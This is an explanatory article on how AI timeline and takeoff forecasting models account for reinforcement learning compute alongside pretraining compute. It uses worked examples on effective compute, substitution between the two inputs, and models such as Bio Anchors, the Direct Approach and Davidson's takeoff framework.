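# How AI timeline and takeoff models count reinforcement learning compute

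## Pretraining, reinforcement learning and effective compute

Forecasters use timeline models to predict when AI will first reach a stated milestone, such as doing all of an AI developer's coding work. They use takeoff models to predict how quickly AI will improve once it can do much of the AI research itself. Many of these quantitative models have one main input, the amount of computation ("compute") that developers use for training.

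For years, training compute was fairly easy to interpret because nearly all of it went to pretraining. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, estimates that pretraining made up 90 to 99% of the total when EU lawmakers were drafting the AI Act. Since late 2024, developers have devoted a growing share to reinforcement learning (RL), which uses chips differently and may improve capabilities at a different rate per unit of compute.

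### Counting computation

The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, meaning one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. People write training totals as powers of ten and call each factor of ten an order of magnitude (OOM). An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025), and large training runs achieve perhaps 30 to 40% of that peak. At 30%, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 100,000 H100s about 39 days and cost roughly $185 million at $2 per chip-hour.

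In pretraining, a language model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right token more likely. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses the standard estimate of about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, with 2 to make the prediction and 4 to work out how every parameter should change. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. According to Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, OpenAI increased the amount of pretraining a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and much of the progress between those models came from that increase.

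### How reinforcement learning spends compute

RL begins with a pretrained model and a set of tasks, ideally ones with answers that a program can check, such as maths problems with known solutions or coding jobs with tests. Patel and Kourabi (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, walk through GRPO, the algorithm that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its R1 model. It goes like this:

1. The model receives a question and writes several complete attempts at it, anywhere from a few to hundreds. Engineers call each attempt a rollout.
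2. A grader scores every attempt. For maths it can compare the final answer with the known one, and for code it can run the tests. Where no clear right answer exists, another language model can mark the attempt against a rubric.
3. The training software changes the parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely.
4. The updated model starts on a fresh batch of questions, and the loop repeats.

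In pretraining, a model learns from text that already exists, while in RL it learns from its own attempts at problems. It cannot simply reuse old attempts, because every update changes the model that wrote them. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of ways to speed up the process, identifies generating new attempts as the bottleneck. RL on a small set of questions can therefore take a lot of compute. Patel and Kourabi give the example of one RL stage for Alibaba's Qwen model, which used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs but still took substantial compute.

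Writing attempts is also slow. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) attributes this to the model producing one token at a time, each depending on those before it. The update step, by contrast, can process a finished attempt all at once. *SortedRL* (2026) explains that the chip must also keep reloading the model's parameters from memory, so memory bandwidth limits speed more than arithmetic does. In three production workloads that *Seer* (2025) measured, writing the attempts took 63 to 87% of each training loop's time. The survey cites earlier measurements of about 70%, 85% and, where outputs are long, over 90%.

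This is why engineers describe RL as mostly inference, meaning running a model rather than updating it. Inference takes most of the time, but it makes up only a quarter of the operations in the accounting above, where writing an attempt takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token and updating the model on it takes 6. If writing takes 70% of the time and grading takes almost none, the chips perform operations about seven times more slowly while writing than while updating.

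The RL share of a training run depends on whether one counts FLOP, chip time or money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pretraining achieves 15 to 35% of a chip's peak speed and RL only 5 to 20%, though their appendix gives 1 to 10% for RL. At the midpoints of these ranges, a FLOP of RL needs between two and five times as much chip time as a FLOP of pretraining. A developer could therefore split its chip time evenly between the two and still record far more FLOP for pretraining.

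Even a FLOP total for RL alone leaves a lot out, because runs with the same total can divide it very differently among writing attempts, updating the model and grading. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) varied this split while holding the total roughly constant, training small Qwen models on maths problems. With simple rule-based graders, the runs with the best training reward often used about 72% of their FLOP for updates. With a learned grader, which is itself a model that needs compute, the best share was about 44%. These were small runs with one algorithm and two attempts per question, and the paper does not present either number as a general rule.

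### How large the RL share has become

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), until around September 2024 most language models used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, including RL. OpenAI then released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, which it had trained with RL to work through a problem at length before answering.

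Most figures since then come from outsiders, because the large developers disclose little. One example is Epoch's estimate of the reinforcement learning compute for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Microsoft's technical report gives 90 update steps, each with 64 problems and 8 attempts per problem. Epoch read an average length of 10,000 tokens per attempt off a chart, which makes about 460 million tokens in total. It then multiplied by the model's 14 billion parameters and by 6 FLOP per parameter per token to get about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Using 8 FLOP instead of 6 would raise the estimate by a third, which is small compared with the uncertainty about attempt length.

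Epoch researcher Ege Erdil estimated about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly two trillion generated tokens and a cost of around $1 million for DeepSeek-R1. For 2026, the clearest statements come from the coding-tool developer Cursor, in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) and *Introducing Composer 2.5*.

| Model | RL compute relative to pretraining | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (2024) | probably under 10% | Outside estimate, Epoch AI, assuming GPT-4o as the base |
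| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | about 20% | Outside estimate, Epoch AI |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (2025) | under 1% | Outside estimate, Epoch AI, from chip-hours Nvidia reported |
| Phi-4-reasoning (2025) | under 0.01% | Outside estimate, Epoch AI, from Microsoft's report |
| Composer 1.5 (February 2026) | over 100%, counting all post-training | Developer's statement, Cursor |
| Composer 2.5 (May 2026) | 85% of all compute went to "additional training and RL" | Developer's statement, Cursor |

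The rows are not very comparable. Nvidia and Microsoft first fine-tuned their models on worked solutions from other reasoning models, which probably reduced the amount of RL they needed. Cursor builds on a base model that another company pretrained, so its ratio may be a poor guide to the ratio at a laboratory that does its own pretraining. The 85% for Composer 2.5 also covers more than RL. Cursor continued pretraining the same base model for Composer 2.5's predecessor before starting RL, and if it did so again, 85% is an upper limit on the RL share.

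There are public growth rates for RL compute at the biggest developers, but hardly any absolute figures. OpenAI showed a chart in which o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, which came four months earlier. Epoch infers that the chart's axis shows RL compute alone. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that spending $1 million on the RL stage instead of $0.1 million was "enough to get huge gains", and that companies were working to increase this to hundreds of millions and billions. That June, Patel and Kourabi still called RL spending small compared with pretraining. A month later, xAI announced that it had used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, took this as further evidence of a general shift. The newsletter Interconnects warned against treating xAI's slide as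 precise, since its vertical axis had no labels.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, fits the same pattern. Epoch thinks OpenAI trained it with less total compute than GPT-4.5 by concentrating on post-training a smaller model, and SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all share one base model, GPT-4o. Both are inferences by outsiders. No comparable 2026 figures for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google appear to be public, so outsiders can't say with confidence whether those companies now use more compute for RL than for pretraining.

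RL compute cannot exceed total training compute, which limits how long it can grow faster than the total. Epoch put RL's growth at ten times every three to five months and the growth of total training compute at about four times a year. Starting at 1% of pretraining and growing tenfold every four months, RL would match pretraining in about ten months, after which it could grow only as fast as the total. The room left for faster growth is the RL runway. Epoch expected in 2025 that it would run out within a year or so, and Composer 1.5 suggests that at least one developer has used it up.

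### Effective compute and software efficiency

Better methods let developers do more with the same chips, and forecasters account for this by estimating effective compute. Epoch AI defines effective compute as physical training compute multiplied by software efficiency in an explainer on software progress. Software efficiency is the number of FLOP needed with a reference year's methods to match one FLOP used with today's methods.

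Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, using methods twice as efficient as those of the reference year. The model's effective compute is 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so it should be about as capable as one trained with that much compute using the old methods. With only 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer could match a model that used 10²⁶ FLOP and the old methods. If physical compute then quadruples over the next year and software efficiency triples, effective compute rises twelvefold, to 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

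"Software" here includes data as well as algorithms. The explainer gives a guess that efficiency grows about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, but cautions that existing estimates largely miss post-training. Using a single multiplier also assumes that a better method helps equally at every scale. In one comparison the explainer cites, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, beat an older design by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

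### What the two kinds of model do with it

A compute-based timeline model projects physical compute from spending and chip supply, multiplies it by projected software efficiency to get effective compute, and then applies a rule that connects effective compute to ability. The rule may be a threshold of effective compute judged sufficient for human-level work. It may also be a trend in a measure such as time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would need. The forecast is the date when the projection reaches the milestone.

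A takeoff model adds a feedback loop in which better AI does more of the research, the research raises software efficiency, and higher efficiency yields better AI, or more copies of it, on the same chips. The central parameter is the return to software research, which is roughly how many times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if this number is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below 1. Published estimates fall on both sides, according to Epoch's explainer. Forecasters call it a software-only takeoff when the loop accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips. A takeoff model also has to account for experiments, which use most of the chips. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024.

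Timeline and takeoff models both have to account for RL compute somehow. Suppose a developer has used 10²⁶ FLOP on pretraining and has another 10²⁵ available. Epoch's database adds the two kinds of compute without weighting them, so it would record 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP whether the extra went to pretraining or RL, even though the resulting models could differ a great deal. OpenAI's o1, in its high-effort setting, scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, while GPT-4o scored 48%. Epoch judges that the same small amount of extra pretraining would have achieved almost nothing. However, part of the gain came from inference scaling, which means using more compute each time the model is run to get better answers, and Ord contends that RL itself is extremely inefficient.

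Adding pretraining and RL compute together would be harmless if one could replace the other at a fixed rate at any scale. Small experiments give some reason to doubt this. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share of compute to use for RL rose from 5% to 32% for one small model as the total budget grew. Do forecasting models count a FLOP of RL the same as a FLOP of pretraining, and should they?

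## Three ways to represent reinforcement learning in a compute model

People use the word "fungible" for two different claims about pretraining and RL compute. The first is that the same chips can do either job, and the second is that a FLOP produces the same gain in capability in either job.

The hardware claim is mostly true, since a developer can move chips between pretraining and RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* pretrained small chess-playing models on eight Nvidia H200 chips and also used eight H200s for RL. A FLOP of RL costs more because chips work more slowly during RL, but forecasters can't infer from that cost what the FLOP achieves.

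Only the claim about results affects how a forecasting model should count RL. If one FLOP of RL always improved a model as much as five FLOP of pretraining, a forecaster could multiply RL compute by five and add it to pretraining compute. A fixed multiplier doesn't work if the ratio falls as developers scale up RL, or if it depends on how much pretraining came first.

### The three formulas

Let P be pretraining compute, R be RL compute and S be software efficiency. A forecaster can combine them into effective compute, E, in three ways:

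- Generic compute: E = S × (P + R)
- Algorithmic progress: E = S × P, with the gains from R inside S
- Separate input: E = S × F(P, R), where F is some function that has to be estimated

The generic formula is the simplest. According to Epoch AI, the Biden administration's executive order on AI, since revoked, used the same sum, adding pretraining and post-training compute and comparing the total with a threshold. The formula needs only a total, which outsiders can sometimes estimate from a developer's chips and the length of the run. But RL barely changes the result while R is small. If OpenAI's o1 used 10% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, which is the top of the likely range, the formula raises its compute by 0.04 OOM.

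The algorithmic progress formula counts RL as an algorithmic improvement, like a better optimiser or a cleaner dataset. Epoch AI takes this view in its explainer on software progress, which lists the first reasoning models as an example. This was reasonable when RL used little compute. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 10% to 71% on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, over 8,000 RL steps that used a fraction of DeepSeek's pretraining compute. From the outside, a gain this large from so little extra compute looks much like the result of a new training recipe.

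However, RL compute is a recurring expense. A developer has to pay for it again with each new base model, and pay for more each time if it wants further gains, whereas a recipe improvement such as a better optimiser benefits every later model at almost no extra cost. A forecaster who includes the gains from RL compute in S and extends the trend is assuming that R will keep growing as fast as before, which it can't do once the RL runway is used up.

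Forecasters can also mix the two formulas by accident. Epoch's database includes RL in training compute, while its explainer counts the arrival of reasoning models as software progress. Each choice is defensible for its own purpose. But anyone who takes compute growth from a source that includes RL, and software growth from a source that counts RL's gains as software progress, will count some of the same progress twice.

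The separate input formula avoids both problems at the cost of an additional unknown, because somebody has to say what F looks like.

### Substitutes and complements

Economists have a standard function for combining two inputs, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use it to combine computing power and human labour in AI research. With P and R as the inputs, it is:

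F(P, R) = [w × P^ρ + (1 − w) × R^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much pretraining matters relative to RL. The elasticity of substitution, σ, sets how easily one can replace the other:

- If σ is infinite, the two are perfect substitutes and F is a weighted sum. With equal weights it is half of P + R, which is the generic formula apart from a constant.
- If σ is above 1 but finite, they are partial substitutes. Either can replace the other, but each further replacement takes more of it.
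- If σ is exactly 1, F becomes P^w × R^(1 − w). Each tenfold increase in R then adds the same number of OOMs to F at any scale.
- If σ is 0, they are strict complements and F is the smaller of P and R. More RL is useless unless pretraining grows with it. (If the right proportion were ten to one, say, a forecaster would multiply R by ten first.)

The table shows how many OOMs F rises when a developer holds P at 10²⁶ FLOP and increases R tenfold, twice, with equal weights.

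| σ | Relationship | R from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | R from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Perfect substitutes | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 2 | Partial substitutes | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 1 | Dividing case | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | Complements | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 0 | Strict complements | 1.00 | 0.00 |

If RL and pretraining are perfect substitutes, RL contributes little while it is a small part of the total and a lot once it is most of the total. If they are complements, RL contributes a lot at first, when it is the scarce input, and little later, when pretraining is scarce.

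o1 gained a lot from a small amount of RL, which doesn't fit an unweighted sum of RL and pretraining compute. A forecaster could explain this in two ways. A FLOP of RL might be worth many FLOP of pretraining, at a fixed rate, in which case the gains should get larger as R catches up with P. Or RL and pretraining might be complements, and OpenAI had a strong base model that was short of RL, in which case the gains should shrink. Early results can't distinguish between these explanations, which have very different implications for the next tenfold increase in RL compute.

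The CES function also gives implausible results at the extremes. If σ is 1 or less, a model with no RL has an effective compute of zero, although purely pretrained models can do useful things. The fitted law in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* has a similar problem. It predicts that performance rises linearly with the logarithm of RL compute, so at low enough compute the predicted score falls below the model's score before RL. The paper therefore sets a floor at the pre-RL score. If σ is above 1, the CES function implies that RL on an untrained model would work given enough compute. The same paper describes this as impractical for language models at present, because a model that writes random text almost never earns a reward.

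*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model to show why the inputs might be complements. A student network makes six yes-or-no decisions in a row, and in the RL stage it learns only if it gets all six right. A student that guesses succeeds in one of every 64 attempts on average, while one that gets each decision right 90% of the time succeeds in 53% of attempts. The same RL compute therefore produces far more learning in a student that is already fairly good. In this model, the initial skill comes from supervised fine-tuning, a stage between pretraining and RL in which the student gets feedback on every decision.

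Pretraining determines how much of the relevant information is available to the student, which sets a minimum error that RL can't remove, however long it runs. Quadrupling the pretraining data roughly halves that minimum. This is the pattern we would expect if pretraining and RL are complements and RL is plentiful. But it results partly from the experimental setup, which freezes what the student learned in pretraining, whereas real developers usually keep updating the whole network. The networks also have only one layer.

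There is some experimental support for a ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* trained ten versions of a 20-million-parameter chess model with different amounts of pretraining, and estimated the success rate at which RL would level off for each. The estimates ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for better-pretrained versions. The paper doesn't give estimates for larger models, because those runs would have needed about ten times more RL compute to level off.

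But neither study supports using one CES function at all scales. If a FLOP costs the same in both stages, the best ratio of R to P under a CES function is ((1 − w)/w)^σ. This doesn't depend on the budget, so the best RL share should be the same for small and large runs. In the chess experiments, the best share rose with the budget. Patel and colleagues find that it first rises and then falls, as supervised fine-tuning takes more of the compute. The chess estimates are imprecise because performance hardly changes near the best split, but the upward trend remains when the researchers allow for this. A CES function is probably best treated as an approximation over a limited range, and its values of w and σ may be wrong at budgets a few OOMs larger.

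Using F also means assuming that developers allocate R well. That depends on the model's size as well as the split between writing attempts and updating. Wilhelm and Kao point out that, with a fixed budget, a larger model gets fewer attempts and fewer updates because each token takes more compute.

### How RL gains turn into software progress

An example shows what happens when a forecaster picks the wrong formula. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any published model. Suppose that over one period a developer keeps P at 10²⁶ FLOP, increases R from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and makes no software improvements. Suppose also that one OOM of R is worth a third of an OOM of P. Capability gains are measured in OOMs of pretraining, or how much P alone would have had to grow to produce the same gain.

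R rises by 2 OOMs, so capability rises by 2 × ⅓ = 0.67 OOM. Total compute rises from 1.01 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁶, or only 0.30 OOM. A forecaster who uses the generic formula therefore attributes 0.30 OOM of the capability gain to compute and the other 0.37 to software progress.

In the next period, RL compute can no longer grow faster than pretraining compute, and the developer doubles both. Doubling is 0.30 orders of magnitude (OOM), so the true gain is 0.30 from pretraining plus 0.10 from RL, or 0.40 in total. The forecaster expects 0.30 from compute and 0.37 from software, or 0.67 in total. The forecaster therefore predicts a 4.7-fold increase, while the true increase is 2.5-fold.

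The algorithmic progress formula does worse here. P didn't change in the first period, so the forecaster attributes the whole 0.67 to software and predicts 0.30 + 0.67 = 0.97 for the second period.

| Formula | Period 1: due to compute | Period 1: due to software | Forecast for period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic compute | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Algorithmic progress | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Separate input, one OOM of R worth ⅓ OOM of P | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
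| Separate input, one OOM of R worth ½ OOM of P | 1.00 | −0.33 | 0.12 |
| What really happened | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

The fourth row shows that a more detailed formula isn't necessarily better. A forecaster who treats RL as a separate input but sets its value at a half instead of a third would conclude that software had got worse and would predict 0.12. This is off by 0.28, slightly more than the generic formula is.

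The generic formula can also underestimate growth in software efficiency. If the developer had instead kept P at 10²⁶ and raised R from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, total compute would have grown by 0.74 OOM and capability by 0.33. The forecaster would then have inferred that software efficiency fell by 0.41 OOM. The error changes sign because a constant exchange rate per OOM means that the rate per FLOP falls as R grows. With P at 10²⁶, an extra FLOP of RL is worth 33 FLOP of pretraining when R is 10²⁴, but only a third of one when R is 10²⁶. The generic formula always counts it as one.

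The size of the error also depends on the units. In a CES function with σ = 1 and w = ¾, one OOM of R still adds as much as a third of an OOM of P, but doubling both inputs adds 0.30 OOMs instead of 0.40. In these units, the generic formula predicts a gain of 0.50 OOMs for the second period, which is still higher than the true gain of 0.30.

Uncounted compute also makes efficiency gains look larger than they are. Epoch AI notes that developers often use a large model to help train a smaller one, and that estimates of training compute usually leave out the large model's compute. An analyst who compares the small model's capability with its recorded compute will therefore find a big efficiency gain. DistilBERT, an early example of this technique, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. That is a gain of more than thirtyfold only if the larger model's training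 compute is ignored.

### What data would tell the formulas apart

Data on capability over time can't show which formula is right, because all three fit perfectly. Any function F can be made to fit by dividing each model's effective compute by F(P, R) and calling the result software efficiency. In the example, every formula reproduces the first period's gain of 0.67 exactly.

The second period also helps less than one might expect. When the gain is 0.40 instead of 0.67, a forecaster can say that software progress slowed from 0.37 to 0.10 using the generic formula, or from 0.67 to 0.10 using the algorithmic progress formula. Both explanations are wrong but fit the data, and rejecting them would require a separate estimate of software progress.

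Economists have had the same problem with capital and labour for decades. From one economy's output, inputs and prices over time, they can't separate how easily machines replace workers (the elasticity of substitution) from whether new technology favours one or the other. They usually assume that technology follows some smooth path, but then the answer depends on that assumption. *Are factor biases and substitution identifiable?* tried a popular method of this type on Canadian data and concluded that the data didn't determine the elasticity well. The smoothness assumption is especially doubtful for AI, because RL compute began growing rapidly in the same period that developers were presumably improving their RL methods fastest.

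Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from how the mix that companies choose responds to relative prices, using 27 observations from four AI companies. When they used raw research compute as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. When they used the number of near-frontier experiments that the compute could run, they estimated it at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and suggests strict complements. They don't claim to know which version is right.

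That method would probably work even less well for P and R. It requires the price of one input to change relative to the other, but pretraining and RL run on the same chips, so cheaper chips make both cheaper. The relative price changes only if developers improve more at using chips for one than for the other, or if some other cost, such as building RL tasks, changes a lot.

What would work is a grid of models. A developer would train several base models with different amounts of pretraining, run different amounts of RL on each, and keep the algorithms and data fixed, so that S is the same for all of them and drops out of every comparison. The formulas then make different predictions:

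- Under generic compute, any two models with the same P + R should perform equally well.
- Under algorithmic progress, the amount of RL shouldn't matter once the recipe is fixed. A more generous version lets S depend on R, and then a given amount of RL should be worth the same number of OOMs of pretraining on every base model.
- If RL is a separate input, the researchers can find the combinations of P and R that give equal performance and estimate F from them. The more sharply those combinations curve, the lower σ is.

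The more generous version of representing reinforcement learning as algorithmic progress is equivalent to representing it as a separate input with σ = 1, so experiments can't distinguish the two. Their forecasts differ only if the forecaster forgets that the gains depend on R.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* comes closest to such a grid, with 36 combinations of pretraining and RL across four model sizes. A tenfold increase in RL compute raised performance more for models that had seen more pretraining data, and a 1-billion-parameter model trained on maths text showed a similar pattern. If compute were generic, we would expect the opposite, because the same RL compute would be a smaller share of a larger total. The results are evidence that pretraining and RL make each other more effective, but they aren't conclusive, because puzzle scores needn't rise evenly with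 effective compute.

The same experiments suggest that there may not be a single F, because the value of RL depends on which capability a forecaster cares about. RL consistently raised the chance that a model solves a puzzle in one try. It did much less to raise the chance that at least one of 16 tries succeeds, and by that measure, more pretraining was often a better use of compute for the larger models.

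The law's other weakness is extrapolation. When it was fitted without one of the model sizes and then used to predict that size's results, the typical error was under 2 percentage points for the three smaller sizes (20, 50 and 200 million parameters) but about 5 for the largest (680 million). RL in these experiments used at most about 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a millionth of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

Public data on frontier models is much less useful than a grid. Even if developers disclosed their RL compute, a list of released models couldn't show, as Epoch AI points out, what would have happened if, for example, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with ten times more compute and the methods of the time. Developers sometimes release several models that seem to share a base, as outsiders believe OpenAI did with o1 and o3. If the methods stayed the same, such a series can show what more RL achieves at one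 level of P. An exchange rate also requires knowing how much more pretraining would have achieved the same gain, which the series can't show.

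## Models built on a compute requirement: Bio Anchors, the Direct Approach, Davidson and GATE

Four well-known models forecast AI progress by estimating how much effective compute a training run would need to reach some level of ability, then projecting when developers could afford it. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote the first, usually called Bio Anchors, in 2020. In 2023 Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, and Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson built a takeoff model on her framework. Epoch released GATE in 2025, which puts the same kind of calculation inside a model of the world economy.

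The Direct Approach has the simplest version of the calculation. According to Epoch AI, a milestone becomes achievable in the first year when

A × I × F > T

Here A is algorithmic progress since the starting year, I is what a developer will spend on its largest training run, F is the number of FLOP per dollar, and T is the effective compute that the milestone requires. I × F is physical compute (P + R in the previous section), and A corresponds to S.

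None of the four models has a separate term for RL. RL compute can enter through I × F, and the gains from it can enter through A. A forecaster can also raise T if the milestone needs a kind of training that uses more compute for each thing learned, and Bio Anchors has a parameter for this.

### Bio Anchors and the effective horizon length

Cotra estimated the compute requirement by comparing AI training with biology. Her low estimate is the computation a human brain performs in its first 30 years, about 10²⁴ FLOP. Her high estimate is a guess at all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. Between the two, she estimated the compute needed to train a neural network that takes about as much compute to run as a brain does. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) takes about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP from her report as a rough central estimate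 for its own requirement, with a range of 10³³ to 10⁴¹. The AI Futures Project has criticised anchors based on the brain, but the parameter that matters for RL doesn't depend on them.

That parameter is the effective horizon length. It is roughly how much experience a model has to process, on average, before it can tell whether a small change to its parameters made it better or worse. A model that is learning to predict text finds out after every token. A model that is learning to run a business might have to work through months of simulated decisions before it gets one useful signal. The requirement is then

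T = n × c × h

where n is the number of training examples, c is the compute needed to process one unit of experience, and h is the horizon length in the same units. Cotra made separate estimates for short, medium and long horizons, which run from seconds to years. Because h is a plain multiplier, a horizon that is a thousand times longer adds three OOMs to the requirement.

RL seems to fit this description. Epoch estimates that Phi-4-reasoning wrote about 10,000 tokens per attempt, and each attempt received a single score. If pretraining has a horizon of one token, then RL on that kind of problem has a horizon of about 10,000, and the formula raises the compute requirement by four orders of magnitude.

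But the formula applies h to the whole training run, whereas developers use RL only for part of it. If a milestone would take 10³² FLOP with a horizon of one token throughout training, it would take 10³⁶ FLOP with a horizon of 10,000 tokens throughout. Now suppose the model can learn 99.9% of what it needs by pretraining on ordinary text, and only the remaining 0.1% of examples have the long horizon. Those examples would take 10³³ FLOP instead of 10²⁹, bringing the total to about 1.1 × 10³³, almost three OOMs less than the formula gives.

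The amount learned from each score isn't fixed either. In the mathematical model by Patel and colleagues, a student that is already fairly good learns much more from the same RL compute than one that guesses, although both have the same horizon. R1-Zero improved sharply on competition maths with a small fraction of DeepSeek's pretraining compute, which also suggests that a strong base model can learn over long horizons with much less compute than h implies.

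Bio Anchors can account for compute-intensive RL, but only by raising the compute requirement for a milestone. Multiplying T by h has the same effect as dividing all available compute by h, including the compute used for pretraining. Cotra's supply side projects spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress, and counts every FLOP the same, so the forecast doesn't change if a developer moves half of its budget from pretraining to RL. For h to capture that shift, a forecaster would have to apply it only to the RL stage and let it fall as the base model improves, which would amount to treating RL as a separate input.

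### The Direct Approach

Epoch derives its compute requirement from how well language models predict text. It reasons that if an expert can't distinguish a model's writing from another expert's, even after reading something as long as a scientific paper, the model can probably do the thinking such papers require. Epoch chose writing scientific papers as an example of a task whose automation would be transformative, meaning its effects would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution.

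To turn this into FLOP, Epoch uses a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated in 2022 by pretraining many language models of different sizes:

L = E + a / N^0.34 + b / D^0.28

L is the model's average prediction error per token, N is its number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in its training text, and a and b are constants. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. The gap L − E measures how much worse the model is than a perfect predictor. It also determines roughly how much evidence each token gives a reader that a machine wrote the text, so the reader needs more tokens to be sure when the gap is smaller.

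Epoch then needs two numbers that nobody has measured well:

- How long the model's writing has to hold up. Epoch's 80% interval is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens.
- How many more tokens a human judge needs than an ideal judge would. Epoch's median guess, informed by an internal poll, is 53 times as many.

In an example with mid-range values, a model's writing must pass as human for 20,000 tokens. An ideal judge would learn as much from about 380 tokens as a human judge learns from 20,000. If the judge counts as confident at odds of ten to one, the gap L − E must be about 0.006 in the units of the scaling law. The combination of parameters and training text that reaches this gap with the least compute takes roughly 10³⁴ FLOP.

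The compute requirement is very sensitive to the length of the text. Under this scaling law, making the gap ten times smaller takes about 6.5 OOMs more compute. If the text had to be indistinguishable from human writing for 200,000 tokens instead of 20,000, which is still within Epoch's interval, the requirement would be over a million times larger.

Epoch regards the result as a soft upper bound, because there may be a more efficient way to automate reasoning than training a model to imitate human writing. It therefore multiplies the number of OOMs between 10²⁵ FLOP and the requirement by 5/7. In the example, this lowers the requirement from 10³⁴ to between 10³¹ and 10³² FLOP.

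T is therefore measured in FLOPs of pretraining. The numbers in the scaling law all come from pretraining runs, and the quantity that has to fall is the error in predicting human text. RL instead makes a model more likely to produce answers that score well, which may not be what a typical person would write next. But the supply side counts total physical compute, so compute used for RL counts in full toward T even though it may not reduce the prediction error at all. If half of a training run's compute went to RL, this would overstate progress toward T by 0.3 OOM, which is small compared with the uncertainty about T.

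The error in the other direction could be much larger. RL may let a model reach the milestone without getting close to perfect text prediction, and Epoch's adjustment is meant to cover shortcuts like this. But the adjustment is a fixed fraction that Epoch chose in 2023, so it doesn't change with the amount of RL.

The term for algorithmic progress doesn't include RL either. Epoch starts from a rate of 0.4 OOM a year for image recognition models and multiplies it by a guess about how progress on transformative AI might differ. A forecaster who replaced this with a recent rate for language models that includes the gains from reasoning models would risk counting RL twice, once in a lower compute requirement and again in software progress.

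With Epoch's default settings, the model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050, with a median of 2029. Epoch said these weren't its all-things-considered views.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson's 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About AI Takeoff Speeds*, addresses how long the transition to advanced AI would take, as well as when it would happen. It uses a training requirement like Cotra's for AI that could do every cognitive task. The *GATE* paper gives Davidson's median estimate of this requirement as 10³⁶ FLOP.

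He added a second, lower requirement for AI that could do 20% of those tasks, weighted by their economic value. The FLOP gap is the number of OOMs between the two requirements. If the gap were four OOMs, for example, AI could do 20% of the tasks after a training run of 10³² effective FLOP and all of them after one of 10³⁶. If effective compute kept growing twelvefold a year, developers would cross that gap in about 3.7 years.

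They would probably cross it faster, because in Davidson's model AI speeds up its own development. The size of the largest training run depends on how much companies invest, how good their chips are and how efficient their software is. All three can grow faster as AI takes over more tasks, including research tasks. How much faster depends heavily on the returns to software research. Cotra's model and the Direct Approach instead take their trends as given.

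Davidson also included a trade-off between training and runtime compute. An AI that falls short of a task's training requirement can still do the task if it gets enough extra runtime compute. Developers could therefore automate some tasks earlier than the training requirement suggests, though each task would be expensive to run.

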